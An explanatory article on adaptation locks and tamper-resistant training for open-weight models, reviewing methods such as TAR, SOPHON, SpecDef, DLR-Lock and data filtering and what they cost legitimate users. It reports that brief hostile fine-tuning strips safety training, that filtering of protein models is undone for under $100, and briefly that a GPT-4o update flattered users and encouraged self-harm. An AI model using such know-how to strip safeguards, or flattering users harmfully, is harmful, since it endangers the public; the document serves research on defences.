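# What locking AI models against fine-tuning would cost legitimate users

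## What is an adaptation lock, and why would anyone want one?

An adaptation lock is a change that a developer makes to an AI model before publishing it, so that anyone can still run the model but further training becomes costly or ineffective. Researchers have proposed such locks since 2022 for models that the public can download. Most of these researchers hope to stop people from retraining the models for harmful purposes, and some also want developers to control who profits from retrained versions. But people use the same tools to retrain models for good purposes, and a lock may stop them too.

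### Weights and open-weight release

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its weights, billions of numbers that the developer sets by running text through the model and correcting its predictions. This first and longest stage of training is called pretraining. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts the amount of text used at trillions of tokens.

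Some developers keep a model's weights on their own servers and sell access. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. People often call these models "open source", but most releases leave out the training data and training process (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). The most capable open-weight models are now mostly Chinese. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, and notes that some open-weight models are small enough to run on a personal device.

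Suppose a clinic wants help turning doctors' notes into letters to patients without sending the notes to an outside company. It downloads an open-weight model and runs it on site. The letters are fluent, but the model misreads the clinic's abbreviations and doesn't follow its usual layout. The clinic can write longer instructions or train the model on its own notes.

### Ways of adapting a model

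Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. The clinic would collect pairs, each with a doctor's notes and the letter the doctor wrote from them. For each pair, the training software measures how far the model's predictions differ from the real letter, then shifts the weights slightly to make the real letter more likely. After many steps, the clinic has a derivative, a new model made from the base model it downloaded.

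The clinic can also leave the original weights fixed and train a small set of added weights, called an adapter. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) reports that LoRA reduced the number of trained weights by a factor of about 10,000 on GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, with no apparent loss of quality. A later variant also stores the fixed weights in a less precise format, and it reduced the memory needed for fine-tuning by a factor of 15.

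Whether a small organisation can train a model at all often depends on memory. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes when it runs. Fine-tuning all of its weights in the usual way takes about eight times as much, because the software must also store a correction for every weight and running averages of past corrections. That is about 128 gigabytes, not counting intermediate results, while a common data-centre processor has 80. A fifteenfold cut would reduce the total to about 9 gigabytes, which a good gaming computer can hold.

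Continued pretraining trains a model on large amounts of raw text, usually to teach it a new language or field. The clinic would not need example pairs. It would train the model on its whole archive to teach it the abbreviations and phrasing, and would probably fine-tune afterwards.

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token, according to a rule of thumb in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Apple. Suppose the clinic has 10,000 pairs of 500 tokens each and goes through them three times on a rented processor that sustains 400 trillion operations a second. Training the model with 8 billion weights would then take half an hour. An archive of two million notes, or a billion tokens, would take 33 hours. Ten billion tokens of text in a new language would take two weeks, and pretraining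 the same model on ten trillion tokens would take 38 years on the same processor.

| Kind of adaptation | Data in the clinic's case | Processor time | Memory | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 10,000 pairs | Up to half an hour | About 9 GB with coarse storage | One skilled developer with public tools |
| Fine-tuning of all weights | 10,000 pairs | Half an hour | About 128 GB | A professional team |
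| Continued pretraining | Two million raw notes | 33 hours | About 128 GB | A professional team that can also clean large bodies of text |

These are best-case figures for a small model, and real projects need several trials. They fit Casper and colleagues' estimate that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The skill levels for adapters and full fine-tuning are based on Tse and colleagues, who add that even running the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise. The clinic's largest expense may well be the time doctors spend checking 10,000 letters.

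### What a lock does

An adaptation lock should interfere only with training the downloaded model, and the clinic should still be able to use the model as before. Sakamoto and colleagues therefore require that the locked model perform almost as well as the original on every task and that adapting it take more resources than adapting the original.

The locking factor is the processor time needed to adapt the locked model divided by the time needed to adapt the unlocked one to the same standard. Both figures are for the working method that takes the least processor time, including failed attempts. With a locking factor of ten, the clinic's half-hour of fine-tuning becomes five hours, which is a nuisance, and its 33 hours of continued pretraining become two weeks, which might end the project. No lock can raise the factor without limit, because a user with enough money can always pretrain a new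 model or train one to imitate the locked model's answers.

Locks differ in what they are meant to block. A targeted lock is meant to block training only in chosen harmful domains. The developer typically rehearses the harmful training before release and adjusts the weights until that training works poorly. If this works, the clinic notices no difference. A general lock hampers training for every purpose, including the clinic's. Sakamoto and colleagues, whose lock is general, accept that it hinders harmless users more, but argue that no choice of malicious training data avoids its effect. The developer also does not have to foresee which harms to block.

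"Locking" has other meanings. *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for making an image model useless unless the user inserts a secret trigger into each picture. That kind of lock restricts who can run the model, which an adaptation lock does not do.

### Where the idea came from

In *Self-Destructing Models*, Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) observed that model weights tend to leak. Meta released its Llama model only to people who applied and accepted its terms, and copies soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Licences bind only those who respect them or whom a court can reach. Henderson and colleagues therefore proposed altering the weights themselves so that anyone adapting the model to a harmful task would need more data, computing and talent, ideally so much that they would do better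 to start from scratch. In a small experiment, they trained BERT, an early type of language model, so that it largely resisted retraining to identify people's gender but could still learn to classify their professions.

Two years later, *SOPHON* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "non-fine-tunable learning". Earlier methods could make a model perform badly in a forbidden domain, but retraining on a few samples restored its performance. *SOPHON* was designed to withstand that retraining. In tests on image classifiers and generators across seven restricted domains, fine-tuning the protected models took about as much effort as training from scratch, or more.

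Both of these were targeted locks. Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues introduced the phrase "model locking" in their 2025 paper, *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*. They aimed to make training too slow and unstable to succeed on any task. They compared their lock with digital rights management, the copy protection on films and music, and with the laws against circumventing it.

### The safety motive

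Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as help with building a weapon. When they run a model on their own servers, they can also add filters and suspend customers who misuse it. After an open-weight release, any user can delete the filters, and the developer no longer sees what people do with the model. The trained refusals remain, but only in the weights, which more training can change. According to Casper and colleagues, a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning have consistently undone even the best safety training. People have released thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards, and modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

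A developer also cannot take back an open-weight release. When outside evaluators found in 2025 that an update of OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, the company restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. The stakes rise as open-weight models improve. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading ones trail the best closed models by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities.

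Safeguards can also weaken by accident. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens a model's refusals, so the clinic could end up with a less safe model. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, distinguish these accidents from motivated attacks. Making fine-tuning modestly harder may be enough to prevent accidents, but a lock against attackers has to deter the most capable of them, because one team that strips out the safeguards can publish the result for everybody else. Rosati and colleagues state that no known method definitively prevents the training of open weights.

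The safety case is also political. Henderson and colleagues warn that if people regularly adapt open models for harm, regulators may restrict access to the models. Even a lock that worked imperfectly could then help keep open release legal.

### The commercial motive

Pretraining is expensive, and a company that publishes its weights lets others build on that investment for very little. *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) complains that users who adapt a model cheaply are "effectively capturing value that would otherwise belong to the original trainer". It also cites safety and the risk to a developer's reputation when a harmful derivative carries its name. The proposed lock applies to fine-tuning in general, but a secret lets "authorized" users fine-tune more effectively than others. A related proposal, *OML* (2024), goes further and would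 have owners authorise and charge for each use of a model that people run on their own machines.

Licences can forbid unpaid commercial derivatives, but nothing in the downloaded file enforces them. A developer that earns nothing from open release may stop publishing weights, which would leave the clinic with no model to download. Some users could therefore be better off with a locked model than with none.

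The commercial motive, however, leads to a different kind of lock. A targeted lock would be enough for safety if it held, but it would do little for revenue, because the derivatives that compete with a developer's own products are mostly harmless. A developer that wants to be paid for those derivatives needs a general lock and a way to give paying customers access, and the clinic becomes one of the users it intends to charge. When a developer defends a general lock on safety grounds, it is reasonable to ask why a targeted lock would not be enough. Evidence that targeted locks are inadequate would be a good answer.

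### Are locks in use?

No widely used open-weight model appears to ship with an adaptation lock today. Casper and colleagues reviewed the technical reports of several well-known image and video generators and of ten families of language models, the most downloaded from each leading organisation among those released in 2025 up to October. They found no mention of training to resist tampering, though they note that this does not prove there was none. A strong general lock on a popular model would still be hard to hide, since people who tried to fine-tune it would soon find that they could not. A targeted lock could more easily go unnoticed.

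Developers have relied on testing and gradual release instead. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, from August 2025, describes how the company fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, to see what an attacker could do with it. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) reports a similar study of Inkling, a model the company published for people to customise. The company calls reducing dangerous capabilities through training data curation or later interventions "an active research question rather than an established solution". The Chinese developer Z.AI gave vetted security partners access to GLM-5.3 first and published the weights only after its safety evaluations.

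Adaptation locks are still research proposals. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls one prominent family of tamper-resistance methods "early-stage and technically demanding", and in November 2026 Tse and colleagues still listed tamper resistance among the central open problems. Researchers do not agree on how to measure it. Studies of defences had each chosen their own attacks and metrics, so *TamperBench* (2026) tried to supply a common test, which put 21 open-weight models through nine kinds of tampering. Companies also have little incentive to develop these safeguards because, as Casper and colleagues observe, the investment is risky and the safeguards will only ever resist tampering up to a point.

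## Can a lock block harmful training and leave the rest alone?

A targeted lock can do this in part. The few published tests suggest that it can leave harmless training largely intact when that training is unrelated to the blocked domain, but these tests are small and most use easy tasks. When legitimate work falls within the blocked domain, as vaccine research does if a developer blocks virology, the lock hinders researchers as well as attackers.

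### Rehearsing the attack

Many targeted locks borrow from meta-learning, a family of methods for finding starting weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly. A developer who wants a lock reverses the aim and looks for starting weights from which the model learns one forbidden task badly. Henderson and colleagues built their self-destructing models this way, with one loop inside another:

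1. The developer copies the current weights and picks a fine-tuning method that an attacker might use.
2. In the inner loop, the developer fine-tunes the copy on the forbidden task for K steps and records its error after each step.
3. In the outer loop, the developer goes back to the original weights and shifts them slightly, in the direction that raises the copy's average error on the forbidden task and lowers the original's error on a permitted task.
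4. The developer discards the copy and starts again.

Write θ for the original weights, θₖ for the copy's weights after k inner steps, and L for the error on a task. Each pass of the outer loop then lowers

L_permitted(θ) − (1/K) · [L_forbidden(θ₁) + … + L_forbidden(θ_K)]

Henderson and colleagues ran 50,000 passes, tuning the simulated attacker's learning rate (the size of its training steps) as they went so that the model trained against competent attacks. Training against simulated attacks of only 16 steps kept the locked model about as bad at identifying gender as an untrained one, even when the test attacker trained it for up to 1,000 steps.

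*SOPHON*, the lock for image models, has a similar structure. Deng and colleagues wrote its objective in two parts and looked for the weights θ that minimise

−E[L_restricted(φ(θ))] + μ · E[L_original(θ)]

Here φ is a fine-tuning process drawn from a set that an attacker might use, φ(θ) is the model after that fine-tuning, and E is an average over examples and processes. The term before the plus sign, "fine-tuning suppression", rewards high error in the restricted domain after fine-tuning. The term after it, "normal training reinforcement", rewards low error on the model's original task, and μ sets the balance between the two terms. The software alternates between them and simulates up to 50 rounds of fine-tuning at a time.

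Neither part rewards the model for learning a new harmless task. The objective protects what the model can already do, so if the model can still learn anything else, that is a side effect. Henderson and colleagues acknowledged this gap and left it to future work. Given a few examples, their locked model learned to classify professions better than ordinary BERT, but profession classification was also the permitted task in the outer loop, so the model had already trained on it.

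Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied the idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion weights. Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), first scrambles the model's internal responses to text from the forbidden domain. The inner loop then simulates attacks of 64 steps, and 750 passes of the outer loop minimise

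λ₁ · E[L_resist(attack(θ))] + λ₂ · L_retain(θ)

The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between L_resist and L_retain. L_retain keeps the model's predictions on ordinary text accurate and its internal activity close to the original. The choice of L_resist was critical. When the outer loop raised only the attacker's error, the model learned to produce very large errors in the first few steps of an attack and small ones afterwards. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore rewarded the attacked model for spreading its predictions evenly over all possible tokens. The simulated attacks then failed from beginning to end.

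This lock makes the model less accurate even for people who never train it. With the biosecurity version, accuracy on general questions outside the blocked subject fell from 67.3% to 54.7%. It fell from 68.2% to 56.5% with the chemical version and from 68.2% to 60.7% with the cybersecurity version. The clinic would probably notice a loss of that size in its first batch of letters.

### The economics test

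Tamirisa and colleagues also tested whether their locked models could still learn something harmless. They trained the biosecurity-locked model on economics texts and tested it on high-school macroeconomics and microeconomics questions. Its accuracy rose from 59.7% to 64.7%. On hazardous biology questions, where guessing would score 25%, its accuracy rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. The model with the chemical lock improved from 58.6% to 62.8% in economics, while its score on hazardous chemistry fell from 28.4% to 27.5%.

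A targeted lock can therefore let a model learn from harmless training and still survive that training. The test doesn't support much more than that. Tamirisa and colleagues report no score for an unlocked model trained on the same texts, so the locking factor is unknown. An unlocked model might have gained ten points, or reached the same score in a tenth of the time. Some of the improvement may also be recovery, since the lock had already lowered the model's general accuracy by more than twelve points.

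The training also used a learning rate a tenth of that in a biosecurity attack plotted in the same paper, so each step changed the weights less. Economics is far from biology, and chat models have already learned a good deal of economics. Training on a language the model can barely read, or on the clinic's private abbreviations, would be a much harder test. A result from one model with 8 billion weights is weak evidence about models many times larger.

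### Trainability

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, wanted a defended model to resist harmful training, including training on data the defender had never seen, and to remain as good as before at harmless tasks. They also required what they called trainability, which means that the model can still learn harmless tasks about as quickly as an undefended one.

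Suppose an undefended model reaches a certain score on a harmless dataset after t₂ training steps. The defended model should reach about the same score after t₁ steps, where

|t₁ − t₂| ≤ ε

and ε is a small tolerance that the developer chooses. If a step costs the same in both models, a trainable model has a locking factor close to one on harmless tasks.

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues call this condition optional, because a defence without it would still stop attackers. But they warn that such a defence would create strong social pressure to undo it for innocent reasons. That is a security problem as well as an inconvenience, because if the clinic and thousands of users like it all want a lock removed, somebody will probably publish a way to do it, and attackers could use it too.

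They also recommend testing trainability on tasks that models do badly without training, such as turning prose into structured data, so that there is a large improvement to measure. High-school economics is a weak test by that standard.

### What later defences measured

These early methods have many successors. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) classifies fifteen defences, twelve of them from 2025 or later. Booster simulates a single harmful training step and penalises the model if that step makes it better at the harmful task. CTRAP and SEAM are meant to make harmful training wreck the model's general abilities, leaving an attacker with a model that obeys but is useless. For legitimate users whose data resembles the harmful data, that could be worse than slow training, because their model might get worse at everything.

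Other methods reshape the error surface that training descends. *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* (2025) analyses how to make this surface steep in some directions and nearly flat in others for a harmful task, which slows ordinary training methods. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) shows that this is not enough if the surface is steep around the released weights, and proposes placing the model on a plateau. Whatever their design, published targeted locks have mostly failed under determined testing, as Zloczower and colleagues and *TamperBench* both found.

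No one seems to have published a count of how many defence papers test trainability. Neither of the two broad comparisons measured it. Zloczower and colleagues retrained defended models on harmful data only. *TamperBench* includes harmless fine-tuning, but to simulate accidental damage to safeguards. Its experiments score the resulting models on harmfulness and general knowledge, but not on the task the user wanted to teach.

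Papers from 2025 and 2026 vary a good deal. The method in the 2025 condition-number paper is meant to make fine-tuning difficult for the harmful task "but not for other tasks". The paper's analysis covers a simple case, in which the attacker trains only a final layer on top of fixed features. The 2026 paper reports that its method largely preserves trainability.

Sanyal, Ray and Mandal (2026) make the broadest comparison in *AntiDote*. Their defence replaces the simulated fine-tuning with a second network that generates hostile adapters, which takes less compute. They fine-tuned models with and without defences on four standard benchmarks, mixing in one harmful example for every four harmless ones. Average accuracy afterwards was 66.2% for the undefended model, 66.4% for AntiDote, and between 64.2% and 65.8% for five other defences, including TAR at 65.3%.

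A loss of two points or less would be good news for the clinic, but the benchmarks are all in English and cover general knowledge, school mathematics, everyday inference and logic puzzles. The comparison also omits scores from before the fine-tuning, so it is unclear how much any of these models learned. Final accuracy doesn't measure training speed either, so a lock that tripled the cost of training could pass the test.

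### A gate for training examples

In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to separate harmful from harmless training one example at a time. Each training example produces a correction to the model, called the gradient, which passes backwards from the output through the earlier layers. Their Unidirectional Safety Gate sits after the last main layer and is meant to block the gradient when the example is harmful.

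Let h be the row of numbers that represents a token at that point in the model. The developer collects 100 harmful examples and computes a fixed matrix W for which hW is close to zero on all of them. The gate multiplies h by the single number hWhᵀ, and another layer reverses the multiplication, so that the model's answers stay the same. Every term in the gate's own gradient contains hW, so the correction fades wherever hW is near zero. In the version that Huang and colleagues tested, a cut-off τ settles the matter, and the gate blocks the correction whenever

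‖hW‖ / ‖h‖ ≤ τ

The bars stand for the length of a row of numbers. A higher cut-off blocks more harmful examples, but also more harmless ones.

Huang and colleagues set τ high enough to block every harmful example in their reference set. Gates built from two of their three datasets still let through all the harmless examples. Gates built from the third, BeaverTails, a collection of harmful questions and answers, let through 79% of them in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights and 69% in a Llama model with 8 billion. If gates blocked the clinic's letters at similar rates, the model would learn nothing from between a fifth and a third of them, and the clinic would have no obvious way of telling which.

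The model also may not learn from harmless fine-tuning that gets through the gate. In the main experiments, the gate leaves the models' ordinary answers unchanged, and accuracy on general questions stays at 66% and 60% for the two models. But the results don't include how much either model improves after harmless fine-tuning. The design also assumes that users cannot remove or bypass the gate. Huang and colleagues call this a "partially protected" release, and an ordinary open-weight release has no such protection.

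### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data. Later training still works normally, and the model just starts with less dangerous knowledge, so data filtering isn't quite a lock. But it has a better record than the locks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes it as a state-of-the-art way to keep models benign after modification. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text on dual-use biology, which serves both research and weapons. The models kept their general abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning.

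In October 2026, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere tested filtering on protein language models in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. These models treat a protein as a string of letters and learn to fill in missing ones. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein, and developers usually release them with open weights. The team pretrained models of the widely used ESM-2 design at five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights. They trained some on all the data and others on data from which they had removed viral proteins, using four filters of different widths. The widest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, 4.8% of the entries, and the narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, 0.11%.

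The filtering mainly affected predictions for viral proteins. In the model with 650 million weights, the widest filter raised prediction error on viral proteins by 0.161 nats, a standard unit for such errors. On other proteins, it changed the error by no more than 0.006 nats at any model size. The team also calculated the rank correlation between predicted mutation effects and laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement. In the model with 3 billion weights, filtering out all viral proteins lowered the correlation by 0.124 for viral proteins and left it practically unchanged for the rest.

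The effect was uneven within the blocked domain. In the largest model, about three quarters of the loss in prediction accuracy was on retroviruses, the family the unfiltered models handled best. For some other families, predictions of mutation effects got almost no worse. Filtering a whole subject out of the training data can therefore weaken a model mostly in one part of that subject.

The protection did not last. Fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored almost all of the lost performance at every size, and it was cheap.

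| Weights in the model | Computing needed to restore prediction accuracy (10¹⁸ operations) | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under 0.04 | Under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–79 |

The cost estimates for the smaller models use the hourly price and efficiency that Maiwald and colleagues assumed for the largest model. Recovery took at most 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the 315 billion used in pretraining. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that undoing the language-model filter in *Deep Ignorance* would also cost less than $100, given suitable data.

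The cost rises with model size, so filtering might be a real obstacle in much larger models. But the team trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, all with the same design, and did not count the cost of finding and preparing the data. They also measured skill at predicting viral proteins, which is not the same as the ability to cause harm.

### Legitimate work inside the blocked domain

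A vaccine group and someone who hopes to make a dangerous virus worse may both want to train a model on the virus's proteins. If they use the same data and method, the software computes the same corrections, whatever they intend to do with the result. Their locking factor is therefore the same, and a targeted lock obstructs the vaccine group as much as a general one does. People who build content filters or cyber defences have a similar problem because they also train on harmful material.

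A vaccine group can restore the capabilities that data filtering removed from a protein model for less than $80, which is good for medicine but also makes filtering a weak safeguard. If a perfect lock multiplied that cost by a thousand, both scientists and attackers would need about $80,000. That price could shut out a university laboratory with a small grant without stopping the well-funded attackers who worry governments most. Defenders of locks could reply that it would still stop more attackers than scientists, because legitimate institutes usually have more money and expertise than criminals, and this may be true of large pharmaceutical companies.

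How much legitimate work a filter blocks depends on which viruses the developer chooses to remove. Phage therapy treats bacterial infections with viruses that infect bacteria but not people. A filter on all viruses removes the proteins these researchers need, while a filter on only the viruses that infect humans keeps them. Maiwald and colleagues found that the damage to their 650-million-weight model was largely limited to the viral families they had removed. Developers could therefore spare phage researchers with little loss of safety. The same approach would not spare most vaccine researchers, because human vaccines target viruses that infect humans.

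The line between harmful and legitimate training is harder to draw for language models. TAR's developers tested expert-level knowledge in biosecurity, chemistry and cybersecurity as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, reasoning that a model without the expertise would also lack the hazardous part. A lock built on that proxy blocks expertise that many scientists use for ordinary work.

A lock can also hinder people who work outside the blocked domain. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that harmless users must keep text from that domain out of their training data, or their fine-tuned model may perform poorly. After first releasing their paper, the team discovered a significant amount of forbidden text in their own general-purpose instruction data. A clinic with two million notes about infections and poisonings can hardly be sure of removing such text when the specialists who built the lock missed it.

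The set of blocked uses could also change. Henderson and colleagues let the developer decide which uses count as harmful. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues suggest that future work might extend the approach to areas that are high-risk but not explicitly harmful, such as health, law and finance. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tested their filter on medical knowledge as a stand-in for something dangerous, and removed it effectively. Their method cuts individual tokens instead of whole documents, which does less damage to neighbouring subjects, but this would not help a clinic if medicine itself were the target.

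A more precise lock can reduce the harm to neighbouring fields, but it cannot distinguish between two people who need the same knowledge. Someone has to check who they are and what they intend, for instance through vetted access. Maiwald and colleagues point to a technique that might help, which concentrates dual-use knowledge in a small part of a model's weights during training. A developer could then publish a version without that part and offer the complete model to trusted researchers.

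## What would a lock on all fine-tuning cost an ordinary user?

A general lock works the same way whatever the training data, so the clinic faces the same obstacle as an attacker. In published tests of one general lock on small models, the original model needed as little as one-thirteenth of the computation to match the locked model's result. With ordinary software, the locked model needed roughly 15 to 190 times as much processor time as the original. People who never train the locked model also get slower and less accurate answers.

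### The locking factor as a formula

Sakamoto and colleagues give the locking factor a formal definition and write it as κ, the Greek letter kappa. Let f be the original model, g the locked one, T a task and p a level of performance on that task. C_T(f → p) is the cost of the cheapest method that brings f to level p, in hours on one AI processor. A lock has locking factor κ, greater than one, if for every task and every level

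C_T(g → p) ≥ κ · C_T(f → p)

Failed attempts count towards the cost, so if the clinic has to try ten learning rates before one works, it pays for all ten.

Because the inequality must hold for every task, κ is a guaranteed minimum, and the clinic's own factor could be much higher. κ is also hard to measure, since nobody can try every method. An experiment gives a ratio for one task and the methods the researchers tried, and a cheaper way of training the locked model would lower that ratio. Because κ is a ratio of costs, the number of projects a lock would stop also depends on each project's budget.

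Private Mask Pre-Training, the general lock from Wang and colleagues, depends on a secret for authorised users. SpecDef and DLR-Lock, which make training resource-intensive in very different ways, need no secret.

### SpecDef and the size of a training step

Training moves a model's weights downhill on a surface whose height is the model's error. Curvature measures how quickly the slope changes. Where the surface curves sharply, a large step overshoots the bottom of the valley and lands higher on the other side, so only small steps are safe.

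A model with two weights, x and y, shows the effect. Suppose its error is

E(x, y) = ½ (x² + c · y²)

which is lowest when both weights are zero. The curvature is 1 in the x direction and c in the y direction. With step size η, each step of ordinary gradient descent multiplies x by (1 − η) and y by (1 − ηc). If ηc is greater than 2, y grows at every step and training fails.

If c is 10 and η is 1/c, or 0.1, the weight y reaches zero in one step, while x shrinks by 10% a step and takes 44 steps to fall to 1% of its starting value. If c is 1,000, keeping the old step size would multiply y by −99 at every step, so the step size has to fall to 0.001. Then x shrinks by only 0.1% a step and needs 4,603 steps. Raising the largest curvature a hundredfold makes training about a hundred times longer, even though x still only has to fall to 1% of its starting value.

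Better training methods reduce this slowdown. *Why Momentum Really Works* (Goh, 2017) shows that, on the same kind of surface, well-tuned momentum, which carries over part of each previous step, reduces the slowdown to roughly its square root. A hundredfold rise in curvature then requires about ten times as many steps. A developer locking a model can respond by raising the curvature further.

SpecDef, short for spectral deformation, raises curvature without changing the model's answers. For example, a model might multiply its input by a weight u and then by a weight v. Multiplying u by ten and dividing v by ten leaves the output the same. But any change to v now has ten times its former effect on the output, so the curvature of a squared error with respect to v is a hundred times as large.

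In a real model, each layer's weights form a matrix that stretches its input by different amounts in different directions. These amounts are the matrix's singular values. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues proved a lower bound on the curvature of the whole error surface that rises with the largest singular value of a chosen layer. Their lock uses this in three steps:

1. The developer chooses a few layers and computes their singular values.
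2. The developer multiplies the largest of these by a big number, the multiplier.
3. Next to each altered layer, the developer inserts a compensating layer that shrinks the same directions by the same amount.

The main experiments altered 25 singular values in each of five randomly chosen layers. Treating ten layers of gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with about 20 billion weights, takes under 15 seconds.

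The clinic could not get around the lock by training in tiny steps. Many language models learn nothing at learning rates below about one millionth, because such small changes have no numerical effect. The developer picks a multiplier large enough to push the safe step size below that floor. In tests on hazardous biology questions, a Llama model with 8 billion weights passed 60% accuracy within 26 to 120 training steps, depending on the learning rate. With a multiplier of 10,000, every run at all five learning rates broke down, typically within 10 to 13 steps. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues counted a run as broken when the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, had doubled. On such a model, the clinic's half-hour job would fail and leave the model damaged, rather than take fifty hours.

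SpecDef seems to offer developers little middle ground between a weak lock and a model that nobody can train in the usual way. With a multiplier of 1,000 on gpt-oss-20b, adapter training at one learning rate ended after 16 steps on average and sometimes succeeded, while the unlocked model needed 580 steps to reach the target. The lock had made the loss surface steeper, which led common training software to make larger corrections.

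The published tests cover only training that a developer might want to block, such as training a model to give harmful answers, generate nude images or imitate an artist's style. But the method doesn't depend on the subject of the training, and Rosati, Zeng and colleagues list as a limitation that it "prevents training on all distributions". People who only run the model lose little accuracy, since benchmark scores moved by a point or less. They may need more memory, though, because locking every layer of one model increased its size from 360 million weights to 876 million.

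Rosati, Zeng and colleagues also proved that SpecDef and similar locks can provide only limited security against a knowledgeable attacker. They note that even a lock that takes a substantial training budget to break deters only attackers with little skill or money.

### DLR-Lock and the cost of going backwards

DLR-Lock, the Apple method, changes the model's structure rather than working on the error surface. Most of the tests used Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model with 0.6 billion weights in 28 blocks. Each block has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward part is wide and shallow. It expands the row of 1,024 numbers representing each token to 3,072, then compresses it back to 1,024.

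The developer replaces each feed-forward part with a chain of 141 thin layers that has about the same number of weights in total. If h is the row of numbers entering a thin layer, the row leaving it is

h + a · U · σ(V · norm(h))

*norm* rescales the row, *V* reduces it to 32 numbers, *σ* applies a simple curve to each of them, *U* expands the result back to 1,024, and *a* sets how much of it to add. DLR stands for "deep low-rank residual". The developer trains each chain to reproduce the outputs of the part it replaces, then trains the chains together until the whole model's predictions match the original's. The finished model has 28 × 141, or 3,948, thin layers that run in sequence.

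When the clinic runs the model, the software can discard each layer's result once the next layer has used it. Training also needs a backward pass, which starts from the error in the output and computes a correction for each layer in turn. Those corrections depend on the intermediate results, so the software has to store all of those results or recompute them. A chain of 141 layers produces far more intermediate results than the single wide part it replaced.

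*Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2016) described the usual remedy. The software keeps results only at intervals and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. This cut the memory for a 1,000-layer image model from 48 gigabytes to 7, but required one extra forward pass.

A forward pass takes about two operations per weight per token, and a backward pass takes about four. Recomputing adds another two, so training takes eight operations instead of six, or about a third more computation. The locked Qwen model needs recomputation at the batch size Sakamoto and colleagues used, 8,192 tokens. Without it, the model ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte processor, while the original needed only 38 gigabytes.

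### The bill for fine-tuning

Sakamoto and colleagues fine-tuned both versions of Qwen3-0.6B on WikiText-103, a collection of English Wikipedia articles, and tried four learning rates. The original reached the locked model's best loss, or prediction error, after training on 4.8 times fewer tokens. Since only the locked model has to recompute, the difference in computation is

4.8 × 4/3 = 6.4

Better software cannot remove this factor, so it is the minimum for the training methods tested. With unoptimised code, the locked model took 109 times as many processor hours. Much of the gap between 6.4 and 109 comes from the thousands of small operations in the chains, which use a processor inefficiently. A single training step took 24 times as long as in the original model. Compiling both models, a standard optimisation, reduced that to 5.3 times. Multiplying 5.3 by 4.8 suggests that a user with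 well-optimised software would need about 25 times as many processor hours.

Extra training cannot recover all of the performance lost to the lock. The original model improved until its loss was 2.34, but the locked model stopped at 2.50 and never reached 2.34 at any learning rate. A loss of 2.34 is equivalent to choosing between about 10 equally likely tokens, and 2.50 to choosing between about 12. For a user who needs a loss of 2.34, the locking factor is infinite unless someone finds a better way to train the locked model.

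The clinic's 10,000 pairs come to five million tokens, the size of one of the smaller datasets in the paper. The lock slowed training even with that little data. On a five-million-token slice of WikiText, repeated many times during training, the locked model needed 8.3 times as many tokens and 181 times as much processor time to reach its best loss as the original model needed to match it.

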